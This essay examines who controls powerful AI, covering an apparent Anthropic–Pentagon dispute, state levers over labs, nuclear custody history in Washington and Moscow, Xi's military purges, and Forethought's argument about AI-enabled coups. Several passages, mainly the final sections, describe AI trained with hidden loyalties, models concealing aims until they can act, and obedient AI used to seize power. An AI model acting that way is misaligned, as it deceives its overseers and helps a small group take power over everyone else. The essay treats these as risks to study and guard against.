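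Katsas and Rao accepted the revised argument. A supply chain risk under the 2018 law includes the risk that someone will manipulate a product to deny its function. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), written for a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains that they read "manipulate" as to arrange, operate or control skilfully, and "deny" as to decline to allow. Neither word therefore requires a bad motive, and Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic decides how Claude behaves each time it trains a new version, and the department cannot keep using old versions because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

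Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the verb "manipulate" must mean something deceptive and hostile, because it comes at the end of a list that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". In her view, Congress had not meant to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also said that under the ruling, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

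Henderson has the stronger argument about what Congress intended. A supplier that states its conditions in a contract gives the buyer a chance to go elsewhere, which a saboteur does not. But the majority is right about the technology. Training is one way to control a model, and a customer who receives a finished model has limited ability to find out what its developer trained it to do. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it. Those tests would probably catch a model that refused military work, but might well miss one that behaved normally until a particular situation arose.

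The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and that a lack of trust distinguished Anthropic from other developers. But every developer can shape its AI's behaviour. If that ability makes a company a security risk, OpenAI and Google are risks too, and remain acceptable only as long as officials trust them. A government that took this risk seriously would want to train its most important AI itself. Somebody would still have to do the training, though, and a president might be no more able to check that person's work than Hegseth was to check Anthropic's.

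### Other ways to put pressure on a lab

Government contracts give the state influence well beyond what it spends on AI. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm after the blacklisting, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Hegseth's ban on contractors could have done much more damage. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the military, so the order as written would have forbidden them to supply Anthropic with computing power. If it had taken effect, the government could have stopped Anthropic's research without entering a data centre. Lin found nothing in section 3252 that authorised such a ban.

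The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Congress wrote it with goods such as steel in mind, and it is doubtful whether the Act could force a company to retrain an AI in a way the company thought dangerous. Compulsion would also be a poor way to get trustworthy AI, because researchers forced to do the work would have a motive for the hidden sabotage the Pentagon said it feared, and few people outside the lab could catch them.

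Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose such a requirement on one company by letter, as it did with Nvidia's AI chips in 2022. Showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. AI labs employ many foreign researchers and sell to customers worldwide, so a strict licence requirement could bar some of a lab's own staff from its work and cut off much of its income. This would appeal to a government that wanted obedience, because it could offer to grant the licences later.

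Classification is of limited use against an unwilling company because officials can generally classify only information that the government owns, controls or has paid for. Nuclear secrets are the main exception. A private lab's research becomes classified mostly because the lab accepts classified work, and anyone without a clearance is then excluded from that work.

Clearances could therefore affect who has command inside a lab. Suppose the government cleared four of Anthropic's seven founders and refused the other three. All seven could still vote their joint share, but three would be voting on a project whose results they could not see. A trustee or a director on a safety committee who was refused clearance would be in the same position. American courts rarely second-guess a refused clearance, so officials could weaken one faction in a lab and strengthen another without changing its charter.

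The government could also take over a lab, as President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled eight weeks later that he needed authority from Congress, and he gave the mills back. Both that ruling and Lin's order, which came after 27 days, were fast for a court. But a president who held a winning project for eight weeks might be able to use it to become independent of the Supreme Court, which Truman could not have done with steel mills.

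### Disagreement inside the government

The government was not united behind Hegseth. In April 2026, the month after he declared Anthropic a threat to national security, senior White House officials held what the company called "productive and constructive" talks with Amodei about Mythos, its new model for cybersecurity work. News reports at about the same time said that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos. They also said that NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of Hegseth's Defense Department, had begun using it.

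This is good evidence that agencies bargain with a lab separately when they want what it makes. It also suggests that a lab might survive one department's hostility by making itself useful to the others. In the period after a project wins, several parts of the government might compete for access to its AI, and the lab's leaders could choose which to help.

Congress played a smaller role than the law intended. Section 3252 requires the defence secretary to tell certain congressional committees what milder measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters that discussed no milder measures, and the committees did not ask for more information. At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer described an obvious milder measure, which was to stop buying from the company.

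The courts did restrain the executive, but they ruled in opposite directions a month apart. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Hegseth celebrated the September ruling as confirmation that he had been right, although it left Lin's order in force. Each side could say that a federal court agreed with it. In a dispute over who lawfully commanded an AI, conflicting rulings could leave staff unsure whose orders to follow.

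### A "morally binding" commitment

Four days after the appeals ruling, Amodei was one of about 20 executives and investors at a White House lunch. The others included Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. They and Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment on AI safety, which Trump called "a form of protection". According to Görgen's critical commentary *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), the document encourages companies to adopt internal controls while training models, set up a team to prevent unintended intrusions into other people's systems, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee.

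Zuckerberg said the committee would be each company's own board. No public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that ignores the commitment. The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, mentioned "consequences" without saying what they were. Trump suggested a ten-member committee to oversee the industry, but did not specify its members, powers or starting date.

The commitment therefore leaves each lab's internal balance of power unchanged. An auditor who found that a chief executive had secretly trained an AI to obey him would report to the directors, who might depend on him or be unable to remove him. Outside audits could still help a board that wanted to act. In 2023, OpenAI's directors badly needed evidence from someone other than one frightened executive. Audits would help much more if the auditor could also take the evidence to someone outside the chief executive's influence.

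Görgen points out that the lunch came days after OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the securities regulator. OpenAI signed a voluntary promise, while Anthropic had faced a government-wide ban after refusing two uses of its AI. Different officials made these decisions for different reasons, so they do not amount to one policy. Still, the administration reacted far more strongly to a challenge to its authority than to an accident, and a lab's leaders may reasonably conclude that open refusal is the more dangerous of the two.

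### Proposals for a national project

Some people think the state should not leave superintelligence to companies. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI before China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the researcher OpenAI had dismissed for alleged leaking, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would take charge of the work within a few years, and he thought it should. He argued that a chief executive with superintelligence would answer to almost nobody, while the American government has elections, courts and two centuries of practice at limiting its own leaders.

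Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI considered what such a programme would need in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Much of their concern is security, because they think China would try hard to steal or sabotage the work. They also discuss who would own the system and who would be in its chain of command, two questions that can have different answers.

| Arrangement | Who owns the weights | Who trains the AI | Who can dismiss the project's head |
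|---|---|---|---|
| State laboratory | Government | Government employees | President or department head |
| State-owned, run by a contractor | Government | A company's staff | Usually the company, under government pressure |
| Private lab with a government contract | Company | The company's staff | The company's directors |

A state laboratory would put most of the means of control under one authority, but it would have to persuade well-paid researchers to become civil servants. Under the contractor arrangement, which the government uses for its nuclear weapons laboratories, the government would get expert staff and own the weights, but the staff could still disobey because they would run the machines. The Pentagon bought Claude under the private arrangement, which leaves the developer with most of the power over training. Hegseth objected to the developer having that power.

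Government ownership would also weaken some people who might otherwise resist. Founders would lose their votes, shareholders their shares and trustees their right to choose directors. Suppliers would matter less if the state built its own data centres. Staff would keep their knowledge but could no longer take it to a competitor without risking prosecution.

### The president at the top

However the project was organised, a president would probably head its chain of command. Orders would go through the defence secretary if the Pentagon ran it, or through the energy secretary and the head of a laboratory if the Energy Department did. The president appoints both secretaries, with the Senate's consent, and can dismiss either at will. The choice of department would decide which officials could delay or question the president's orders.

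The Constitution provides two ways of removing a president before the next election, and both are difficult. The House can impeach by a simple majority, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate. Under the 25th Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet (eight of its fifteen department heads) can declare the president unable to serve, and the vice president takes over immediately. If the president disputes this, Congress has 21 days to decide, and he returns to office unless two-thirds of each house votes against him.

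A president facing removal would need the support of only 34 of 100 senators to stay in office if all of them voted. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues warn about this situation, in which a leader survives by keeping the support of a minority large enough to block a successor. Voters would not accept a president supported by only a third of the country, but they might not get another vote before the president became entrenched. The president could also dismiss disloyal cabinet members before eight of them agreed to act.

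The 25th Amendment has an advantage over company charters because it transfers command before the dispute is settled. A vice president would control the project for up to three weeks while Congress settled it. That could protect the country from a president who was misusing superintelligence, but it would also give nine people who wanted the AI for themselves a lawful way to take control of it and use it during those weeks.

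### Winning abroad and losing the constitution at home

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a national race for superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. They accept the assumption, made by supporters of a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Rival states would then have reason to attack before they lost, which makes a great-power war more likely. Developers in a hurry would be more likely to lose control of the AI. A military advantage large enough to defeat any foreign army would also be enough to overcome any opposition at home.

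American institutions can limit presidents because presidents need other people. Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, officials can resign, states can withhold cooperation, and Congress controls the money. If the project's AI could do the work of soldiers and officials and produce its own wealth, a president could ignore all these checks. The United States might then beat China to superintelligence but lose constitutional government.

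Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 4, winning by racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 1. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, the expected value of restraint is 1 + 3q and that of racing is 2 + q. Restraint is better when q is above one half, so treaties and inspections that build confidence could end the race.

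But those numbers are for a country as a whole, and the people who decide whether to race may value the outcomes differently. Winning alone is worth only 3 to the country because citizens might lose their freedom to their own government. The leader who would command the AI does not face that risk and might value winning alone at 5. Racing is then worth 2 + 3q to the leader, exactly 1 more than restraint, however trustworthy the rival is. Both leaders might therefore oppose a treaty that suits both populations. *The Manhattan Trap* is most convincing where legislators, courts and voters still decide whether the race happens, and they would have to decide early.

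Defenders of a national project reasonably reply that if superintelligence is coming anyway, somebody will command it first, and an elected president checked by Congress and the courts is a better choice than a chief executive or the Chinese Communist Party. This argument depends on the window being long enough to include a presidential election. If it lasted only a few weeks, the Constitution would offer little protection beyond the good character of whoever was in office. Critics make the same objection to relying on Anthropic's founders.

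A project could improve these odds in advance. Congress could require that the AI refuse to help anyone stay in office unlawfully, give several branches of government the means to inspect its training, and split the credentials so that no department could run it alone. Supporters would have to defend each measure against the complaint that it slowed the country down in a race. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about two restrictions on Claude, even though it had several other suppliers and Claude was nowhere near superintelligence.

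### The same argument under a different roof

State control would settle some disputes over command. A government has legal authority over its AI and can defend the building that houses it, while a lab may have only the legal authority. Nobody at a state project could appeal to shareholders, threaten to move the staff to Microsoft or claim that a founders' agreement overrode the law. Foreign governments would also know whom to negotiate with.

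A government project would not settle what the AI should refuse to do, which was the question that divided Anthropic from the Pentagon. If the government had owned Claude in 2025, officials would still have had to decide whether to use it for mass surveillance of Americans. Some lawyers, generals and engineers would presumably have objected for the reasons Amodei gave, but they would have been objecting in secret to their own superiors, and Hegseth could have replaced them without a deadline or a lawsuit.

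The public learned about this dispute because Anthropic was outside the government. It could publish its refusal, survive on revenue from other customers and ask two courts to intervene, and one did within a month. An engineer at a classified project could go to an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. The inspector general would work in the executive branch, and the president could dismiss them. The committee would be more independent, but it would need to understand the AI well enough to know what to ask, and its members could not tell voters what they found.

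## Who controlled decisive weapons inside a state: Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a version of this problem when they had to settle who inside the state would control the atomic bomb. Both settled it within eight years of Hiroshima. American civilians and officers argued about it in front of Congress and the president, while in Moscow armed generals arrested the head of the bomb programme. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and its leader has spent the past three years removing the generals who command its forces.

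### The army loses the bomb

The US Army built the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, led by General Leslie Groves. After the war it helped draft the May–Johnson bill, which would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over atomic research. Active-duty officers could have sat on the commission and managed its daily work. President Truman urged Congress in October 1945 to pass the bill quickly. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge did not. They objected to military control in peacetime, and to penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaching security. Their campaign in Washington slowed the bill, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg then held it up in the Senate.

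Truman changed sides. In his *Letter to Senator McMahon* (1946), he told the sponsor of a rival bill that the commission should be "composed exclusively of civilians" serving full time. Groves objected to civilian custody of the weapons, but Congress passed the McMahon Act, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over the existing bombs at the end of that year. The armed forces got a liaison committee that could monitor the AEC but had no vote on it.

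The Act let the president direct the Atomic Energy Commission to deliver weapons to the armed forces but, as The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* points out, it did not cover who could order their use. Truman had claimed that decision for himself on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when the army's chief of staff told Groves not to release another bomb "without express authority from the President". Until then Truman had mostly let the army's plans go ahead.

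His order did not become formal policy for three years. *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*, from The President and the Bomb, describes a May 1948 memo in which Army Secretary Kenneth Royall still suggested that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might launch an atomic attack on their own initiative. That September, the National Security Council recommended that the decision belong to the president. Until then, Truman had kept control largely because the military did not have the bombs.

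### The meeting of July 1948

The military pressed hardest for custody during the Soviet blockade of Berlin. On 21 July 1948 the defence secretary, James Forrestal, asked Truman for the entire stockpile. According to an excerpt from *The Most Awful Responsibility* by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2025), Forrestal argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that the people who would drop the bombs needed practice in handling them. He added that the military could store bombs closer to where it might need them, and that its experience would help improve the designs. David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman, replied that the decision was a matter of broad national policy, which only the president could judge.

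Forrestal had a point that the military needed practice handling the bombs. Truman had learned in April 1947 that the country had about 13 bombs, none of them assembled, and no team competent to assemble one. A year later the military had two teams, each able to prepare one bomb every 24 to 36 hours, according to Wainstein's *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, an official history completed in 1975. But the shortage of trained teams also helped Lilienthal's case, because the military's own liaison committee had admitted that the forces were not ready to look after the weapons.

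Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, hurt the military's case by comparing the bomb to goods carried by traveling salesmen. Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." A week earlier, he had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop one. According to the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House* (1948), a record made the next day, Truman added that responsibility for using the bomb was his and that he proposed to keep it. Lilienthal's notes, also published by the National Security Archive (1948), record that the meeting lasted fifteen minutes.

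Truman refused the request two days later. In his formal reply he cited public policy, the close link between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing system and the state of the world. He told Forrestal privately that the coming election had also influenced him. The armed services may have hurt their own case by quarrelling. Truman's budget director, James Webb, told Lilienthal that it would be terrible to give the bomb to "these competing, jealous, insubordinate Services".

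The officers accepted the president's decision and went back to training custodians and rehearsing emergency transfers. They could easily have taken the bombs. At one storage site, 11 AEC employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, including some 200 guards. Civilian custody held because everyone involved agreed that the president had the right to decide, whereas the dictators and allies Svolik describes have no agreed authority to settle their disputes.

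### How the armed forces got the bombs anyway

The AEC lost custody of the bombs in stages, without ever losing a public argument over it. The weapons of the time had a nuclear capsule that crews stored separately and inserted before use, so officials could give the military the rest of the bomb without giving it a working weapon. The AEC proposed this in March 1950. After the Korean War began in June, Truman let the military keep non-nuclear parts overseas, and 89 sets were in Britain by the end of July. By March 1951 military staff were doing so much of the work at storage sites that the AEC's new chairman called its custody an empty concept. In April Truman released nine complete bombs and made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, personally responsible for them.

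| Year | Weapons held by the AEC | Weapons held by the military | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

By January 1961 the US military held about 90% of the country's more than 18,000 nuclear weapons, according to The President and the Bomb (counts from Wainstein). Engineers had developed sealed weapons with no separate capsule, which removed the easiest way of dividing custody. The Soviet Union had also acquired bombs and the means to deliver them, so a surprise attack was a danger. In 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a transfer order would reach a storage site twelve minutes after the president acted. The deputy defence secretary, Roger Kyes, replied that this assumed ideal conditions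 and that the military needed to hold the finished weapons in advance.

Truman's policy failed to keep nuclear weapons in civilian custody, but presidents kept the sole right to order a nuclear attack. Eisenhower did, however, authorise some commanders in advance to use the weapons in certain emergencies. From the 1960s, electronic locks provided some of the control that civilian custody had once provided.

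Civilian custody of nuclear weapons protected against misuse by causing delay, and it became harder to defend as the Soviet threat made delay more dangerous. A project racing to build superintelligence would face similar pressure to drop any check that slowed it down. Once it had won, competition would no longer justify the hurry, but its leaders would have to choose to restore checks that limited their own power.

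### The man with the police and the bomb

Lavrentii Beria had more powers of command than the head of any AI company has today. In August 1945 Stalin signed an edict of the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) that made Beria chairman of a Special Committee in charge of all atomic work. The edict also put him in charge of foreign intelligence on the bomb, and it barred every organisation and individual from interfering in the programme's operations, or asking about them, without special permission.

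Georgii Malenkov was listed second among the members of the supervising committee, which Beria chaired. But the physicist Andrei Sakharov later wrote that Malenkov had known nothing about the work on thermonuclear weapons, because Beria's immediate circle kept the information to itself.

When Stalin died on 5 March 1953, Malenkov became premier. Beria became one of his first deputies and took over an enlarged interior ministry, the MVD, which included the political police. Nikita Khrushchev had a less impressive post in the Party apparatus, and almost nobody expected him to win the struggle for power.

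In *Prestige, Manipulation and Coercion*, the historian Joseph Torigian disputes the many accounts that say Beria's colleagues removed him over policy, especially his supposedly radical plans for East Germany. The leaders' positions on Germany were close, and they kept several of Beria's policies after his fall. Beria also tried hard to please his colleagues. He freed Vyacheslav Molotov's wife from prison the day after Stalin's funeral, cleared the name of Lazar Kaganovich's dead brother, and banned torture. The popularity of his reforms worried the others because it made him stronger.

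Beria's favours did not win him the loyalty that selectorate theory would predict, because his colleagues thought he might destroy them. He had access to files on their part in Stalin's terror, and they believed his ministry was listening to their conversations. His success with the bomb had also raised his standing. According to David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, some people worried that Beria might use the bomb, or threaten to, in a coup. Torigian finds no reliable evidence that Beria was planning a coup.

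### Why the plotters needed generals

Khrushchev approached his colleagues one at a time about the plot against Beria. When Kliment Voroshilov began their talk by praising Beria, Khrushchev said nothing about the plot. Khrushchev recalled that Kaganovich asked who else opposed Beria, and agreed to join after hearing that most of the Presidium, the Party's top body, already did. Kaganovich denied asking. Boix and Svolik's model would predict such a question, since each plotter's safety depended on how many others joined.

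A vote against Beria would have been useless on its own. The Presidium's bodyguards obeyed him, and he "could easily order them to arrest us all", Khrushchev explained in memoirs excerpted in Time's *Khrushchev*. The army was the other large armed force in Moscow, and many of its commanders hated the police. Marshal Georgy Zhukov, who led the arrest, believed that Beria had once tried to have him arrested. Even so, one marshal refused to take part, and General Kirill Moskalenko then agreed.

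Officers normally gave up their weapons on entering the Kremlin, so the defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, arranged for this group to keep theirs. On 26 June they waited in a room next to the Presidium's meeting. Khrushchev denounced Beria. Malenkov, apparently too nervous to hold a vote, pressed a hidden button, and Zhukov came in and ordered Beria to put his hands up. Some members of the Presidium had expected only a demotion, and Zhukov thought they suspected a military coup.

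The officers held Beria inside the Kremlin until about midnight, when thirty armed colleagues replaced the guards around the building, and then drove him to a military garrison. Tank divisions moved into the capital and troops surrounded the MVD's buildings. The commander of the Moscow military region supported Beria, but Zhukov had suggested an exercise that took the commander out of the city. The *Letter from Beria to Malenkov, 1 July 1953*, which Beria wrote from his cell, addresses Malenkov as "Dear Georgii", and in it Beria blamed himself entirely for his behaviour towards him. A special court, whose eight members included Moskalenko, condemned Beria in December, and he was shot.

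Much of this comes from the winners' memoirs, and nobody has found an official transcript of the meeting. Malenkov's former assistant told a very different story, in which Malenkov forced Khrushchev and Bulganin to join in by threatening their lives, though he agreed that Bulganin smuggled officers into the Kremlin. Malenkov told the Party's Central Committee in 1957 that he and Khrushchev had been "without power or means" until they turned to Moskalenko.

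### The weapons programme without Beria

The Soviet Union tested its first thermonuclear bomb on 12 August 1953, less than seven weeks after Beria's arrest. Malenkov had accused Beria of ordering preparations for the test on his own authority, but the new leaders went ahead with it. Siegelbaum, in *Hydrogen Bomb*, counts three Soviet nuclear tests before Stalin's death and sixteen between August 1953 and the end of 1955. A new ministry took over the atomic organisation. Igor Kurchatov stayed on as the programme's scientific director, and he and Sakharov both received the title of Hero of Socialist Labour.

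Beria was an excellent organiser, but by 1953 the programme's scientists and factories could carry on without him, so his colleagues could remove him and keep the weapon. If the programme had depended on knowledge only he had, they would have had to bargain with him or risk losing it.

Beria's control of the police and the atomic bomb programme did not protect him from his colleagues. He could not use an atomic bomb against people sitting at the same table, and the officers cut him off from his police before he could give an order. His case does not show that such control never protects a leader. Stalin had commanded the same police and bomb programme and died in office, though he had also commanded the army, which Beria did not. The plot against Beria might easily have failed if one of the officers had talked or a guard had raised the alarm.

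Beria's colleagues cut the MVD's staff, moved the political police from the MVD to a committee, the KGB, and put that committee under closer Party control. These changes did not make the leadership safe from its own police, and in 1964 the KGB helped remove Khrushchev.

### The Party's army in Beijing

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party rather than the state. Their highest command is the Central Military Commission. The Party and the state formally each have one, but the two commissions share the same members and the Party's has the real power. The chairman has the final say. Deng Xiaoping was China's most powerful leader for most of the 1980s while chairing the commission, though he was never head of state or general secretary of the Party.

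Below the commission, political commissars share authority with military commanders, so an officer who wanted to disobey the Party would have to persuade or bypass a colleague whose job is to enforce its wishes. China has also traditionally kept most of its nuclear warheads in central storage, away from the missiles, much as the United States once kept its capsules apart from its bombs.

Xi Jinping has chaired the Party's Central Military Commission since 2012. He has removed five of the seven members appointed in 2022. In 2023 he replaced the leaders of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles, and dismissed the defence minister, Li Shangfu. In 2025 Xi removed Admiral Miao Hua, who oversaw the forces' political loyalty, and He Weidong, a vice-chairman. In January 2026 the authorities announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice-chairman, and Liu Zhenli,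 the chief of the joint staff.

Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli lost their seats on the state commission on 28 August. AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) reported that this left two active members, including Xi. The other is Zhang Shengmin, a career political officer who has led the commission's anti-corruption body since 2017. On 21 September the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, decided to expel Zhang Youxia and Liu from the Party. The Central Committee still had to confirm the expulsions at a full meeting. According to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026), investigators found the two had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the Party and taken huge bribes to arrange promotions. Their cases will go to military prosecutors.

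The purge extends well beyond the commission. In February, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that Xi had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. Li (2026) reported the estimate in *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges*, an article for the Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Party.

### Strength or insecurity

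One reading is that Xi is secure enough to dismiss anyone. He removed the officers in charge of the nuclear missiles, then China's most senior general, and no unit is known to have resisted. In Svolik's terms, this looks like an established autocracy, in which the leader's allies can no longer threaten him. The removals came one or two at a time over three years, and the commission's remaining members did not visibly act to stop them.

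The opposite reading is that a secure leader would not need to keep purging his generals. The Straits Times' *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption* (2026) describes Zhang as a close ally of Xi, and Xi had approved the appointment or retention of all five fallen members of the commission. The charge that Zhang and Liu formed cliques may mean that Xi feared officers were becoming loyal to each other instead of to him. Ruberry's *Xi purges top generals for ‘disloyalty’* (2026) calls the expulsions the latest in a long series, so the earlier ones may not have solved the problem.

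The official explanation is corruption, which could be true. But if bribery for promotions is common, a leader has grounds to dismiss almost any general, and his choice of targets may still be political.

The lack of resistance is good evidence that the generals were weak, but not that Xi felt safe. A leader who can destroy anyone gives every officer a reason to hide what they think, so he may become less sure whom to trust as he becomes more powerful. Outsiders may learn more from his choice of replacements. A leader is probably confident if he appoints respected commanders with their own followings, and probably not if he leaves the seats empty or fills them with investigators and former bodyguards.

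The purge also removed Zhang and Liu, two of the few serving generals with battlefield experience, which would hurt China in a war over Taiwan. The leader of a winning project would have less reason to worry about such a loss, because no outside rival could take advantage of it.

### Setting one force against another

Many rulers set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the regular army's chain of command, so that no commander can take the capital alone. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. Erica De Bruin tested it in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), using data on security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010.

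De Bruin found that coups were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the regular military with separate armed forces. A separate force has reason to resist a coup that might lead to its abolition, and plotters find it harder to coordinate people who do not share a command. But counterbalancing did not generally deter officers from trying, and creating a new force made a coup attempt more likely in the following year. Regular soldiers resent a rival that takes their money and status, and they may want to act before it is strong. If the two forces fight over a coup, the conflict can grow into a civil war.

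Creating a rival guard can raise a ruler's risk of losing office before it lowers it. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, or about half, succeeded. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year, with even odds of success, so his yearly risk of losing office is 2%. He creates a new guard, which cuts the chance of success to 30% but doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year. His risk rises to 2.4% that year and falls to 1.2% afterwards. Apart from the even odds, these figures are invented. Over a decade, the guard lowers his overall risk. If the window before entrenchment lasted only a few months, a commander who began it by creating a rival security team might provoke resentment without gaining protection in time.

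Beria's fall fits part of this pattern. The MVD had its own troops, and the army resented the police enough to help the plotters. Stalin had been able to play the two forces against each other, but after his death nobody commanded both. Xi has moved away from this kind of division in one respect by putting the People's Armed Police solely under the Central Military Commission in 2018. He seems to rely more on commissars, investigators and frequent dismissals, which makes him heavily dependent on the investigators.

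A lab or state project could counterbalance by giving the weights to one team and the monitoring to another, or by having two separately trained AI systems check each other. De Bruin's results suggest doing this well before the project wins, while those who lose out from the arrangement still have little to gain from a fight.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Preparing and dropping an atomic bomb in the 1940s took many people. One assembly team at an American storage site had 77 technically qualified men, and guards, an aircrew and airfield staff were needed too. Any of these people could refuse, delay or warn someone. Running an AI model already takes far fewer people, and most of them never see what it is being used for.

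Unlike a bomb, an AI could also help its controller detect a plot and plan a response. If Beria had had one with access to messages, calendars and door records, it might have noticed in time that Khrushchev was visiting the other members of the Presidium one by one, and that a group of generals had entered the Kremlin with their pistols. It could also have acted against particular people, for example by cancelling their passes, whereas a bomb could only have destroyed the city they were all in.

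Physical weapons are also easier to count than copies of a model's weights. In 1951 Truman knew that Vandenberg had nine complete bombs and the AEC had the rest. If a faction copied a model's weights, the official custodian might never know.

The greatest difference between nuclear bombs and AI may be that AI could improve itself. Congress took ten months to replace the May–Johnson bill with the McMahon Act, and the bombs that the act put under civilian control in 1946 worked in much the same way as those of 1945. If AI were improving itself during a dispute that long, whichever faction was using it at the start could be powerful enough to ignore the law by the time Congress passed it.

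## Whether AI removes the need for supporters

Rulers have always depended on people who could refuse, like the crews who prepared and dropped atomic bombs. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could end that dependence. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, and all of that AI obeyed one person, a very small group could take over a country, even an established democracy. The paper's main concern is a coup by heads of AI projects, heads of state or military officials.

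If AI could do the work of a leader's supporters, then W, selectorate theory's term for the number of people whose support a leader needs, could fall to one. The leader would have nobody to reward or fear. Founders, directors and generals would lose their bargaining power, even if a charter or constitution gave them authority.

The argument concerns AI far more capable than today's, which would have to beat the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers, and control robots that could replace soldiers and manual workers. Forethought estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030, if AI used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does. That many copies could staff any bureaucracy, but replacing an army would also require the robots.

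### Workers and voters

The same reasoning applies to the public. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories. Even a feudal lord needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. In a worst case that Carvalho considers unlikely, AI and robots would do all the work, and elites would lose much of their reason to pay for public schools or put up with democracy.

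He also cites research on Chinese local governments, which respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and then see less unrest. AI can apparently do some of the surveillance that once took large numbers of people, but police officers still make the arrests.

*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that people who write about the far future underestimate liberal institutions, which have survived earlier crises that were supposed to ruin them. That record is encouraging, but the institutions probably survived partly because governments needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers. The record is therefore weaker evidence that they would survive under a government that needs none of these people.

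### What AI does to W

Forethought describes three developments that would let a leader manage with fewer people.

AI that openly obeys the head of an institution lowers W, since each soldier, official or engineer it replaces is one fewer person who could refuse an order. This can happen without anyone planning an obedient army. In one of Forethought's examples, officials rush to buy military robots as tensions with a rival rise. The president insists that a commander-in-chief's robots should follow his orders, and the developers train them to obey both him and the law without settling which comes first. The robots would then carry out some illegal orders. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said American law might even allow robots that simply obeyed the president, because it wasn't written with a robot army in mind. He thought this would violate the spirit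 of the Constitution.

An AI with a hidden loyalty seems to serve the institution but really serves one person, which makes W smaller than it looks. The directors or generals still believe that this person needs them, so they have no reason to rebel until it is too late to succeed. Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the most likely to attempt this. A president has less need for secrecy because he can publicly claim that the AI should obey him. Researchers have already built demonstration systems that conceal their aims until they can act on them, but so far this deception is basic and easy to discover.

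Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. Everyone else may keep their jobs, but the leader can do more without them. Boix and Svolik's ruler has 30% of the power and needs 60%. If a private AI raised his share to 50%, allies with 10% would be enough, and past 60% he would need none. He could also ask the AI how to get obedient systems into the army and which allies he could safely drop first.

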